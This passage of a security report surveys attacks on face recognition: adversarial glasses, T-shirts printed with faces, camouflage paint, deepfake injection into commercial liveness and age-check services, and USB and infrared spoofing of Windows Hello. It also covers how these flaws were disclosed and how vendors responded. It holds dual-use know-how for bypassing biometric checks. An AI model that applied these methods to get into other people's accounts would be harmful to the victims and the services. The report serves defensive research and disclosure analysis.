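where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of each term. These terms cost the attacker some strength on the computer in return for a pattern that survives printing. The cost can be modest: in a similar calculation by Cohen and Sharif, the heaviest weights they tried reduced digital impersonation from about 92% to 88%.

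Three of the researchers wore the 2016 glasses, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print, and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. They tested the glasses against two neural networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers. Five of the six dodging attempts worked in at least 97% of photographs. The sixth failed completely until the wearer changed to larger frames, and then worked in 80%. He was the only wearer whose training pictures showed him in glasses, so the researchers guessed that the network associated glasses with him.

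Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in about 88% of photographs or more, and the other two in about 16%. In one of the successes, a 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich. These figures count a photograph as a success if the network rated the target as the most likely match. When Sharif and colleagues also required a minimum confidence, two attempts stayed at 100%, two fell to 48% and 75%, and the two weakest fell to zero. The stricter figures are a better guide to login systems, which can reject a face instead of having to choose the closest match from a list.

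### The same idea in the dark

Some face systems use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the visible range and lets a camera work in darkness. It was reasonable to expect these systems to be harder to fool, because their images vary less with the lighting and have one brightness channel instead of three colour channels. Cohen and Sharif tested this by using printed glasses to attack six models, most of them variants of a design called LightCNN.

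Three people wore the glasses. Each tested them against every model, trying to avoid recognition and to impersonate a randomly chosen target, and the researchers took ten photographs per attempt. The wearers avoided recognition in 98% of photographs and impersonated the target in 78%, so near-infrared cameras gave these models little protection.

One of the six models had been adversarially trained on pictures with altered patches. Impersonation against it worked in only 37% of photographs. That figure averages three wearers, who succeeded in ten, one and none of their ten photographs, so it is a poor guide to how a fourth would do. The training did almost nothing to prevent dodging, which still worked in 97% of photographs.

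Cohen and Sharif also tested each pair of glasses on models it was not designed for. Between LightCNN variants, dodging transferred in 23% to 63% of photographs and impersonation in up to 37%. Between LightCNN and a different design, ResNeSt, no physical impersonation transferred in either direction, so an attacker who had built a substitute of the wrong type would have failed at impersonation. The researchers expect that techniques designed to improve transfer would do better, but they did not use any.

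### A face on a shirt

A simpler attack, which needs no calculation, is to wear a T-shirt printed with the victim's face in the hope that the system detects the printed face instead of the wearer's. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues printed 100 computer-generated faces on 100 shirts. At least two of the eight participants wore each shirt in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attack images.

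The researchers first ran three open-source face detectors on the pictures, which on average detected the face on the shirt more than 99% of the time. They then cropped the faces from the shirts and ran them through two matchers, one open and one commercial. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, both accepted about 99% of shirts when the stored picture was the one on the shirt, as it might be if the attacker had copied it from a stolen passport. With a different picture of the same face, the rates were 93% and 97%. Those different pictures were computer-generated variations, which are probably easier to match than photographs of a real person taken years apart. The false match rate was also ten times what NIST allows for a login.

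The experiment did not show anyone getting through a gate. The detectors usually found the wearer's real face as well, and a system that detects two faces may request another picture or alert a guard. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* reported that a wearer who hid their face with their hands or a mask, or tilted their head, would probably get a match. The measurements support this only for hands. The detectors found the real face in 8% of pictures when hands covered it, 97% when the wearer had a mask on, and at least 96% when the wearer looked up, down or to the side.

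The sequel describes a fix outside the face model. In the first study, five methods of detecting presentation attacks did badly on the shirts. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, the best method missed about one attack in eight and rejected about one genuine person in eight. All five methods examined only the cropped face. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) instead used the whole picture and measured how far the lowest face was below the top of the person's body, since a face on a shirt is lower than a real one. This check separated every attack from 152 genuine pictures.

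The perfect score comes from a database in which every fake face is on a chest, every wall is white and only one person is in view. Ibsen and colleagues point out that an attacker might hold the printed face in front of their own, and suggest combining the new check with the old ones.

### Painted faces and simulated ones

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) sought a pattern that people could paint on themselves to avoid being recognised by cameras at protests and elsewhere. They varied only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, looking for a single design that would work on every face. They optimised patterns on four open models and tested the best on ten. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of such privacy tools, traces the physical ones back to the 2016 glasses.

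They first had GPT-5.2 paint the patterns onto existing photographs. The best pattern reduced the models' average accuracy on these images to 26%. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including some with no paint or with a random pattern. With the same pattern on real skin, average accuracy was 80%, ranging from 49% for one model to 97% for another. Average accuracy was 99.5% on bare faces and 95% with the random pattern, so roughly a quarter of the loss came from having any paint on the face.

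The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated their strength. On real faces, most of the models still recognised most people, so the simulated result alone would wrongly suggest that the paint defeated facial recognition.

However, laboratory conditions do not always favour the attacker. The volunteers sat for all their photographs on the same day in good, even light, which makes matching easy. The paint might work better against a street camera system that searches a large gallery. Several volunteers also said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that Apple's match threshold is strict enough for a small drop in similarity to matter, but they do not report how many phones failed to unlock.

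### How far the results carry

The wearers in these studies all stood where the researchers asked and had time to adjust their glasses or paint. A thief would also want the attack to work, so the wearers' cooperation is less of a problem than how few of them there were. Three people are too few to show how an attack varies with age, skin tone or the shape of a face.

The choice of targets is also narrow. Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on physical attacks published from 2016 to 2024. They cite 26 for tests under laboratory control and four for tests of complete systems, such as phones, in uncontrolled surroundings. They found that researchers mostly attacked older, well-known models, and that transfer to commercial systems remained difficult. (Some of the laboratory studies did send their photographs to commercial services, which the next section covers.)

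Products also have more parts than a research model. Researchers often study a model in isolation, but in practice it is one component of a larger pipeline (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). An experiment in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) suggests how much this can matter. Cao, Zhu and colleagues shone coloured light on printed photographs to make a liveness check accept them as live people. Under the best conditions, this fooled a research model 96% of the time. When they tried 500 photographs on the liveness checks of two unnamed companies, the success rates were 10.6% and 3.2%.

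This comparison is not entirely fair to the attack. Cao and colleagues could not query the companies' products often enough to optimise the colours, so they chose the colours, angles and distances at random. They also don't report how often the products accepted the same prints in ordinary light, where the research model accepted 7%. So it isn't clear how much of the companies' 10.6% and 3.2% was due to the coloured light. The researchers did notice that the products had other defences. One rejected many of the pictures because of the odd lighting, and a product that requires the area around the face to be in view can detect the edge of the paper.

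A rate of 10.6% would still worry a bank. An attacker with ten independent tries would get past the liveness check about two times in three. In practice the tries would not be independent, and a service that follows NIST's rules would limit their number.

#### Do real attackers bother?

The limit $\epsilon$ matters less at an unattended door, where nobody would notice a large change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said it was unclear how the usual laboratory assumptions apply to vision systems in use. Cao and colleagues put a similar question to 40 people who said they worked in industry. Of these, 78% thought visible attacks were more harmful than subtle ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. The respondents were most concerned about cheap equipment that anyone could use. The survey is weak evidence because the researchers recruited respondents through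 an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and because one of the examples was the researchers' own coloured-light attack, which respondents rated the most threatening.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include staff of Meta and Norton, argues that actual attackers use simple tactics and describes the evidence for this as abundant. It adds that practitioners remain sceptical of the field despite thousands of papers on attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that looks for intruders on a network, likewise says there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a system.

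An attacker can do without the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who makes random changes, keeps the best and tries again. The search for coloured light worked in much the same way, using only the model's verdict of "live" or "fake". A patient amateur may therefore be able to find by trial and error a weakness that a laboratory found with gradients, at least if the product allows enough tries.

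The lack of evidence is also hard to interpret. When a bank's matcher accepts a stranger, the record shows a match but may not show how the stranger got it. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about priorities. A company that can't yet stop a printed photograph has little reason to worry about optimised glasses. Among the attacks in this section, the shirt deserves attention first because it costs little and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

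### Whom to tell when there is no vendor

A model that anyone can download may be the work of only a few academics who do not know who uses it. A published defence may consist only of a paper and some code.

Tramèr and colleagues offer the clearest example of how to proceed. They chose thirteen defences against adversarial examples that leading machine learning conferences had recently accepted, and broke all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted at one conference. By 2020 nearly all authors were testing their defences against attacks designed specifically to beat them, but those tests were still too weak.

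One of the thirteen defenses altered the network so that even a tiny change to the picture made the output change erratically, which left the gradient useless. This stops an attacker who relies on the gradient, but pictures that fool the network still exist. Tramèr and colleagues note that when a loss is hard to differentiate, an attacker can sometimes do better with methods that only query the model and observe its outputs.

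Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defence and offered to share code or adversarial examples so that the teams could check the results. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues then published the code for all their attacks. They called this responsible disclosure, but unlike in software disclosure, there was no patch to wait for, and their account of the notice mentions no embargo. The teams were best placed to find any mistake in the attacks, and the notice gave them a chance to do so. They also learned from it that their claims of robustness were wrong.

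The more recent face studies took other precautions. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had approval from an ethics panel and withheld the photographs of painted volunteers and the computer-generated versions. Ibsen and colleagues published a defence along with their results and used faces that belong to no real person, though they offer the shirt images to other researchers. Border authorities had already identified printed shirts as a possible attack, so the people who run the gates had some warning. Neither 2026 paper mentions notifying the developers of the models it tested. Cohen and Sharif, who published their code, don't mention it either.

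An ethics panel protects the volunteers, and synthetic faces avoid putting a real person's likeness on a shirt, but neither helps a company that has built a door lock on one of the ten models in the camouflage study. Telling the model's developers might help, because they could put a warning on the download page, where at least new users would see it. If the developers keep a list of known problems, as Cattell and colleagues propose, they should add the result to it.

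Advance notice probably helps little when everybody expects the result, as with another white-box attack on an undefended network. It helps more when somebody is relying on a claim that has turned out to be false, such as one about the strength of a defence or the safety of a type of camera. Cohen and Sharif cite Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as widely used near-infrared systems, but tested neither. Messaging the two companies before publication would have taken little effort, and each could have tried the glasses on its own product.

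## Outside tests of commercial face services

Researchers have to test a commercial product itself to find out whether it would accept a fake. This is quite easy for many face checks, because vendors sell them as cloud services. A customer's app sends a photo or video to the vendor's server, which returns a verdict. Anyone who pays the fee can send a fake and see the verdict without the vendor's help. Researchers who do this may run a legal risk (see the section on vendor policies), and they see little beyond the verdict. The section on red teams covers tests that vendors agree to.

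### Six vendors and one photograph

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested the liveness checks of six large Chinese vendors, which they call BD, TC, HW, CW, ST and iFT. They assumed an attacker who has a single photograph of the victim and knows nothing about the vendor's models. They used deepfake software to turn the photograph into the picture or video each service required, then sent it straight to the server without using a real camera, which makes this an injection attack.

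The vendors sold four kinds of check. The simplest examines one still image. A "silence-based" check examines a short video in which the user does nothing in particular. A voice-based check has the user read out digits that the service picks at random, and an action-based check requires movements such as blinking or turning the head. The random digits and movements should make a recording prepared in advance useless.

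Li and colleagues built a testing framework called LiveBugger. The first of its three parts, the Intelligence Engine, works out which defences a service has. It starts from the vendor's documentation and then tests the claims in it. For example, it sends ordinary videos and then the same videos with the frames shuffled. If both sets pass equally often, the service does not check that each frame follows naturally from the last. None of the six vendors' services made this check. BD claimed to check that a user's lips matched the spoken digits, but it accepted videos in which the lips did not move.

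The Deepfaker Engine makes the fakes, using six deepfake methods. Some put the victim's face onto a video of somebody else, and others animate the victim's photograph. The Analysis Engine then scores the results on four measures:

- **Liveness evasion rate:** the share of fakes that pass the liveness check, including any digits or movements it asks for.
- **Anti-deepfake evasion rate:** the share that pass a separate deepfake detector. Only BD and TC had one.
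- **Face matching rate:** the share that the service matches to the victim.
- **Overall evasion rate:** the share that pass everything at once.

A bank cares most about the overall rate, but the other rates show which defence stopped the fakes. With one deepfake method, nearly all the fakes passed BD's liveness check, but its deepfake detector then stopped every one.

The most successful methods did much better than that:

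| Kind of check | Services tested | Highest overall evasion rates |
|---|---|---|
| Still image | BD, TC, HW, CW, iFT | 56% on TC, 78% on BD, over 95% on CW and iFT |
| Silent video | BD, TC, ST, CW, iFT | over 40% on every service, over 90% on CW |
| Spoken digits | BD, TC, ST, CW | over 60% on BD, about 60% on CW |
| Movements | TC, HW | about 80% on HW |

Asking users to speak random digits added little security, because BD, TC and ST did not compare the sound with the lip movements. CW did compare them, and the fakes' success rate fell to zero until the researchers based the fakes on recordings of someone saying the right digits. Longer strings of digits did not help. Fakes passed HW's test about 80% of the time, whether it required one movement or four.

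The vendors had prepared for an older attack, in which pictures and videos of real people are replayed. When Li and colleagues tried it, BD accepted fewer than 5% of the replays and TC accepted none. A German vendor in a smaller international round had passed laboratory tests for presentation attacks under an ISO standard, but it accepted 84% of the deepfakes in its basic check and 82% in the check that asked for movements. A French service accepted 90% and a Korean one 52%. One vendor's demonstration app, which checked that the frames followed naturally, resisted the attack. The researchers could only reduce its confidence that the video was an attack from 0.99 to about 0.5.

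The table gives results for only the best of several deepfake methods, and others failed completely on some services. BD accepted 78% of fake stills but only 68% of genuine ones because the researchers built each fake on a picture that the service had already accepted. The genuine pictures came from social media and often had poor lighting or an awkward pose. The results for BD's deepfake detector are harder to excuse. It passed about 60% of the fakes made by one method but only 37% of real silent videos. The real videos came from a research collection, so BD's actual customers may have fared better.

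The researchers also used what they learned from probing the services to improve their attacks, raising one method's success rate from 22% to 92% on BD but only from 5% to 20% on TC. TC's liveness check passed 78% of real videos of women and 46% of those of men, and the researchers suggested that attackers could therefore target women. That is plausible, but the experiment used no deepfakes, so it doesn't show that deepfakes of women pass more often.

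### One flaw, many apps

A company that buys a face check from a cloud vendor may also get the check's weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested this on four Chinese apps run by clients of the vendors, which were an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's public services. Each app had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. Volunteers opened accounts and let the researchers attack those accounts. The researchers replaced the phone camera's video with a deepfake of the account holder, and all four apps accepted it. At the airline, a thief could have used this to steal a passenger's air miles. The paper gives no success rate for these attacks, so it isn't clear how many attempts a thief would need.

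Lin, Mercês and colleagues, in *AI vs AI*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, traced how far such dependence can reach. They identified about ten leading vendors of online identity checks. One software company had packaged the vendor IDScan's technology for dozens of US banks, and another had put Microblink's into apps for dozens of European ones. Vendors also delegate work to each other: iProov handled liveness detection for Jumio, for instance. A bank can therefore depend on a face check from a company it has no contract with. (Lin and colleagues stress that a company's place on their map does not mean it is vulnerable.)

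It is better to report a flaw to the vendor first, because the vendor can change the model and the bank probably can't. But until the vendor does, only the clients can limit the damage, for example by having staff review large transfers. Li and colleagues mention reports to the vendors but no separate reports to the four app companies.

A flaw in a vendor's service does not always affect all clients equally. Li and colleagues used the vendors' recommended match thresholds, but a cautious bank could set a stricter one.

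### What the codes hide

The vendors acknowledged the reports, and one announced that it had joined a deepfake detection project. Li and colleagues don't say how long they waited before publishing, or whether anyone repeated the attacks afterwards. The acknowledgements show that the vendors took the reports seriously, but not that they fixed anything.

The researchers paid for their use of the services and kept to the recommended rate of requests. (*FaceSwapGuard* (2025), which tests a way of protecting photos from face-swapping, also used commercial face services under paid licences.) They replaced the names of vendors and apps with codes to reduce the risk to the companies. Attackers who read the paper therefore don't learn which services to target, and no vendor is singled out for a weakness its competitors probably share. This may also make vendors more willing to talk to other researchers.

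Replacing the vendors' names with codes probably doesn't slow down a serious attacker much. The paper describes the vendors' market positions and products, so somebody who knows the Chinese cloud market could guess several of them. An attacker can also buy access and test the services, as the researchers did. When Lin and colleagues monitored criminal forums for two weeks in the summer of 2024, they saw daily advertisements for getting past the checks of Onfido, Jumio, Sumsub and Veriff. Some of these sellers may have been frauds, but they clearly didn't need academics to publish the vendors' names.

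Customers lose more when the vendors aren't named. The paper reports that one of CW and TC accepted over 95% of fake stills and the other 56%, but a bank choosing between vendors can't use that comparison without knowing who they are. The airline's passengers can't use the results to decide whether to turn off face login, if the airline lets them. Other researchers can't return a year later to see whether CW has improved. A vendor that spends money on better defences also gets no credit for them, which makes the spending harder to justify.

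Using codes in place of vendors' names makes the most sense during an embargo. Once the vendors have had a fair chance to act, there is much less reason to keep the names secret, because secrecy then mostly benefits a vendor that did nothing. Customers have even more reason to want the name if retraining can't fully remove the flaw.

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova and colleagues (2021) developed a filter that alters photographs to stop facial recognition from identifying the people in them. They reported that it cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face services to below 1%. They named both companies and released a web tool that anyone could use. They wanted to protect social media users from companies that collect their pictures, which they could not have done by keeping the method secret.

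### Announcements, replicas and named vendors

In June 2021 Adversa AI, a company in Tel Aviv that tests AI systems for security flaws, announced that it had fooled PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of a face on the internet. According to SecurityWeek's *Becoming Elon Musk*, the demonstration used two photographs of Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov. The company uploaded an ordinary one to make sure his face was in the database, and added calculated noise to the other. The second picture still looked like Polyakov to a human viewer, but PimEyes identified him as Elon Musk.

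Adversa AI's *Face Recognition Attack Demo* cites responsible disclosure as the reason for withholding the code and says the company was working with organisations to protect their systems. It does not name those organisations, report any response from PimEyes, or give the number of attempts or the success rate. Eugene Neelou, Adversa's chief technology officer, told SecurityWeek that the attack had also worked on other platforms and that a white paper with technical details would follow.

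One success shows that PimEyes could make this mistake, but it is far too little to support Adversa's claim that the attack transfers to any application that handles faces. The demonstration is also weak evidence about a bank login, because a wrong result from a search engine doesn't let anyone into an account. In *AI Red Teaming*, a 2021 conference talk, Polyakov presented the demonstration alongside a physical test for a client. Patterned glasses had the best success rate of the disguises in that test, but the slides don't give the rate.

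Adversa sells this kind of testing and used the announcement to invite companies to become partners. This commercial interest doesn't make the demonstration false, but it makes it more important for Adversa to publish figures that others can check. Adversa could have published a success rate while withholding the code, because a success rate doesn't reveal how to carry out the attack.

The security software company McAfee tested its attack on a face recognition gate it built itself, not on a live system. *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020) describes a traveller on a no-fly list whose accomplice applies for a passport. The accomplice submits a computer-generated photo that looks like the accomplice to a human official but matches the traveller at the gate. To test this, the McAfee team trained an image generator on 1,500 pictures of each of two researchers, and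 built the gate from an ordinary camera and an open copy of Google's FaceNet matcher. The gate told people apart correctly when given genuine photos, but accepted the wrong researcher when given the generated one. It still rejected a third person, so the generated photo did not match everybody.

This shows that the idea can work when the attacker knows the matcher, but not that it would work at an airport. The team reports no success rate even for its own gate. Steve Povolny, who led the research, told IFSEC Insider that the team would have loved access to a real system. Chick notes that a human official would probably spot the difference between the two people. Using a replica spared the team from having to interfere with border control or send a private report to a vendor. Instead, the team invited vendors to collaborate and called for a standard way to measure how well such systems withstand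 attack.

Lin and colleagues tested live services with deepfakes made from their own passport photographs, some as small as 200 by 260 pixels. Veriff accepted one. After a few tries, another passed IDScan's checks, scoring 99 for being a real face and 87 for matching the document, where 70 was enough to pass. The article names both companies, which the LiveBugger study didn't do, so a bank that uses either one knows whom to question. However, the article doesn't say how many attempts failed, whether Trend Micro warned the two vendors, or how they responded.

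### Age checks in 2026

New laws in many places require adult websites to confirm that visitors are over 18. This has created a large market for vendors that estimate age from a selfie, and many of the sites use one. An attacker can pass by looking like any adult and doesn't need to impersonate a particular person. Results from testing these services therefore don't carry over directly to bank logins, although both kinds of service rely on liveness detection and on trusting the camera.

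Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, examined 154 adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They found 15 vendors, ten of which offered selfie checks. The researchers tried still images, deepfakes, 3D models, recorded videos, video game characters and the kind of live filter that adds wrinkles or a beard. They delivered these in three ways, and counted a service as bypassed if any of the first three attempts worked:

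- A second screen in front of a phone's camera got past five of the ten services.
- Software that imitates a phone, with the fake in place of its camera, got past nine.
- A modified real phone got past seven.

Each of the ten services accepted at least one combination. The filters worked on nine, while the still images and the game characters each worked on only four. Two vendors flashed random colours at the user's face and checked for the reflection. This stopped recorded videos but not a live fake on an imitation phone.

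Vendors often answer reports of a bypass by pointing out that they have a liveness check. After press reports claimed that users had fooled age checks, the chief executive of one vendor, Privately, wrote in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof VPN bypass claims called into question* that his company used both active and passive checks, so a photo was very unlikely to work. He may be right about his own product, but having a check is not much evidence that the check is strong. One of the services that Lavermicocca and colleagues tested told users to turn their heads and still accepted a photograph.

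Before submitting the paper, the researchers contacted 37 vendors and websites. By publication, 12 had acknowledged the report and were taking or planning action, and three of those had discussed improvements with the researchers. The paper names all 15 vendors but gives their results under codes. Customers can learn from it that every vendor had at least one weakness, but not which service accepted only two kinds of fake and which accepted every kind. The researchers published a redacted dataset and offer the full version to people who can show they want it for research or auditing. This seems better than permanent secrecy, since an auditor can compare the vendors and check later whether they have improved.

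Even a perfect face check would not have secured many of these sites. The researchers removed the blur that hid the video from unverified visitors on eight of them. Only three of the 154 sites did anything to stop visitors from avoiding the age check by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. Because a VPN is so easy to use, publicizing a weak selfie check probably doesn't help a determined teenager much.

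#### A vendor answers back

In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) named the vendor they studied, Yoti. They visited a million websites from three US states and found that, in the states that required age checks, Yoti supplied more than 60% of the sites with detectable checks. They then reverse-engineered the software that Yoti runs in a visitor's browser. According to their online summary (Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*), Yoti relies on cryptography in the browser to guarantee that captured images haven't been altered, which a motivated attacker can get around. They know of no way to guarantee this without hardware that authenticates the camera's images, which browsers usually can't use. In a talk proposal hosted by FOSS United, they also report bypassing the selfie check in the browser.

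The researchers also found that when a user proved their age with a credit card, Yoti revealed to the payment company Stripe which website the user was trying to visit. They reported this privacy flaw, and Yoti told them it had fixed the problem. The researchers have not confirmed the fix.

Yoti's public response was much less friendly. Biometric Update's *Yoti challenges academic research, invites independent audit of age assurance platform* reports that Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, called the allegation that the company shares face images with third parties "wholly false". He complained that nobody had consulted Yoti about several of the claims, demanded an apology, and invited the universities to choose an independent expert to inspect its systems.

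The two sides are partly arguing about different things. An article on a Georgia Tech blog says that face images may go to credit card companies, whereas the researchers' own summary says that the card check reveals the website. Tombs's complaint is also compatible with the researchers' account, because they could have reported one bug to the company without showing it a draft of the paper. The objections reported in Biometric Update are about data sharing and do not address the bypass.

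Yoti's offer of an audit is worth taking up, since an inspector with access to its servers could answer questions about data that outsiders can't. Naming the vendor made this exchange possible. It lets readers compare the claims with Yoti's replies and gives the company a reason to present its own evidence.

### What an outsider can't see

When a service accepts a fake, that is solid evidence that it can be fooled, however it works internally. A rejection is much harder to interpret, and in two cases it was not evidence of a good defence. One age-check vendor rejected the researchers' fake identity documents but also their real ones, perhaps because it did not take foreign documents. BD's action-based check returned errors for every suitable video, which customer service blamed on an encoding problem.

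A service may also have defences that apply after it accepts a face. It might check the customer against a fraud database, or flag the account for a human to review the next day. A researcher who stops testing once a fake is accepted would miss both. Testing can also make a service look more secure than it is, because the service might block a researcher for sending dozens of fakes from one account when it would have let a thief through with a single good one.

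A test of one product doesn't show how well the vendor's other products are protected. Two of the age-check vendors, for example, missed injected video in some of their checks but caught it when they compared a selfie with an identity document.

Vendors can change a cloud service without telling anybody. The LiveBugger results describe six vendors as they were during a study published in 2022, and deepfakes and the defences against them have changed a great deal since. If one of the study's attacks failed today, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the vendor had repaired the flaw, raised a threshold or blocked the tester's account.

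Pass-or-fail results also hide how often a service stops an attack. Suppose a service stops a particular fake 70% of the time. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is still about 66%, so testers would probably record the service as bypassed, just like one that stops nothing. If it stopped 90%, the chance would still be 27%. Researchers can correct this without the vendor's help by publishing the dates of their tests and the number of attempts, and by repeating the tests after the vendor announces a fix.

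## Tests of phones, computers and cars on sale

A laptop, phone or car stays the same until somebody updates it, so other people can repeat a test on the same version, whereas a cloud service can change between tests. The maker's name is on the product, so the researcher knows whom to tell about a flaw. But the maker may not fix it, and a fix may not reach products that customers already own.

### Windows Hello and the cameras it trusted

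Windows Hello lets people sign in to a Windows computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Face sign-in needs a built-in or USB camera with both a colour sensor and a near-infrared sensor. According to *Windows Hello for Business past and present attacks* (2025), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security company ERNW, researchers at SySS signed in with a paper printout in 2017. Microsoft responded with an optional feature called enhanced anti-spoofing.

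In 2021, Omer Tsarfati's team at the security company CyberArk attacked the camera connection rather than the face matcher. A USB device identifies itself to the computer, and the USB standard gives the computer no way to check that identity. Windows Hello therefore accepted infrared pictures of the enrolled user from a device posing as a camera, and it unlocked the computer. The device's colour pictures showed SpongeBob, but Windows Hello was using only the infrared ones (Tsarfati, 2023, *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*, first published by CyberArk in 2021).

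The attacker needs the victim's computer, a custom device and an infrared picture of the victim. This makes the attack more useful against a particular journalist or executive than against laptop owners in general. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used it. The disclosure went as follows:

- **23 March 2021:** CyberArk reports the flaw to Microsoft.
- **28 April:** Microsoft acknowledges it, and the two sides meet the next day.
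- **3 June:** Microsoft asks for confirmation that restricting external cameras stops the attack.
- **4 July:** Microsoft assigns the number CVE-2021-34466 and tells CyberArk about the coming patch.
- **13 July:** Microsoft releases the patch and an advisory.
- **4–5 August:** CyberArk presents the work at Black Hat, a security conference.

Microsoft took 16 weeks to release a patch. CERT/CC's default 45-day disclosure deadline would have fallen in early May, nine days after Microsoft acknowledged the flaw. The longer wait did no known harm. Microsoft's advisory, *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021), lists no attacks and no earlier publication of the flaw.

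Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) explains the repair, which makes Windows accept only trusted cameras for face sign-in. Existing users had to enter their PIN once after the update, and new users' computers automatically trust the camera they enrol with. Owners can also block all external cameras. Microsoft offered updates for Windows 10 as far back as version 1803, although customers with that version had to request theirs.

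CyberArk considered the fix incomplete. In an addendum dated 4 August, Tsarfati wrote that an attacker could probably still succeed by duplicating an external camera that the computer already trusted. CyberArk thought the host computer should verify the camera before accepting its images.

Even so, this case fits ordinary disclosure well, because the mistake was in the software around the face matcher and Microsoft could patch it. The disagreement about the patch was also specific enough for Microsoft to act on.

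### The second infrared attack

The 2021 patch restricted which cameras could supply pictures, but Windows Hello still ignored the colour pictures by default. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) exploited this with a presentation attack on genuine cameras. At Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, they spent less than $400 building a screen that displays near-infrared video, which designers of infrared face systems had assumed nobody could buy.

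Researchers played infrared videos of 22 volunteers to Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, and got into every volunteer's account. Camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo were all vulnerable. Videos they generated from ordinary pictures worked in about 98% of attempts on the HP module, but the generator first needed some real infrared pictures of the victim, and it did less well with only one. Enhanced anti-spoofing, which also uses the colour camera, stopped the attack but was off by default.

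Hu and colleagues told Microsoft and the three computer makers on 25 September 2024, the day they confirmed that the attack worked. The computer makers left the fix to Microsoft, which reproduced the attack and in January 2025 promised a fix by June. The researchers agreed to keep their paper private until then. Microsoft released the patch on 8 April, 28 weeks after the report, and the researchers then published their code and hardware designs. They acknowledged that many devices get updates late, especially those kept off the internet, and that the attack works without an internet connection.

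After this patch, people could no longer sign in with their faces in a dark room, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark* pointed out. Microsoft (2025) gave the change one sentence in its release notes, which said that the colour camera must now see a visible face. The trade-off was probably reasonable, since the PIN still works in the dark, but a more prominent notice would have saved some users from thinking that their cameras had broken.

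MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-26644*, classes the Windows Hello flaw as CWE-1039. For VU#425163, some CERT/CC analysts had preferred using that category to assigning a CVE number, but the Windows Hello flaw has both. Assigning it a CVE number was much easier because the flaw belonged to one product and its maker could repair it.

#### A flaw that Microsoft may leave alone

ERNW's researchers found a different kind of problem in Windows Hello for Business, the version for company networks, in a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Someone with administrator rights on a computer can swap the identities attached to two stored faces, so that one person's face opens the other's account. According to Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), this is possible because the computer holds everything needed to decrypt the face database, so an administrator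 can rewrite it.

The researchers told Microsoft about the problem but did not expect a fix. Microsoft had left similar problems unfixed before, and it already offered a protection called Enhanced Sign-in Security. BornCity reports that a proper repair would require extensive reprogramming and that the researchers advised people to switch off the biometric login and use a PIN. They published a demonstration program, and Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reports that they presented the work at Black Hat.

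Leaving this flaw unfixed is defensible for a home laptop, because an administrator can already do a great deal of damage to the computer. It is harder to defend in an office, where a local administrator could use the flaw to sign in to the company's network as a colleague.

Enhanced Sign-in Security processes faces in a part of memory isolated from the rest of Windows. Microsoft says it also prevents CyberArk's attack, but it depends on hardware and firmware installed at the factory, so the owner of an older laptop can't just download it. The University of Michigan's *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello* tells staff that external webcams no longer work for signing in because the university enforces Enhanced Sign-in Security on all managed computers.

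The protected area has also had flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81354* (2026) lists a memory-handling bug in Windows Hello that Microsoft published in September 2026. Action1's *CVE-2026-81354* places the bug in the component that receives data from secure face sensors, where malformed data could let an administrator into the protected area. Like the USB camera flaw, it is a programming mistake in specific versions, and Microsoft could patch it without redesigning the login. The BSI published ERNW's full study in summer 2026. ThreatCluster's *German BSI Report Reveals Vulnerabilities in Windows Hello Biometric Security* (2026) summarises the study's finding that stored face data lacks adequate protection on computers without Enhanced Sign-in Security.

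### Stickers on the road and tape on a sign

Cars use cameras to find lane markings and read signs, and some steer or change speed in response. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Two better-known tests of Teslas show how manufacturers responded to such findings.

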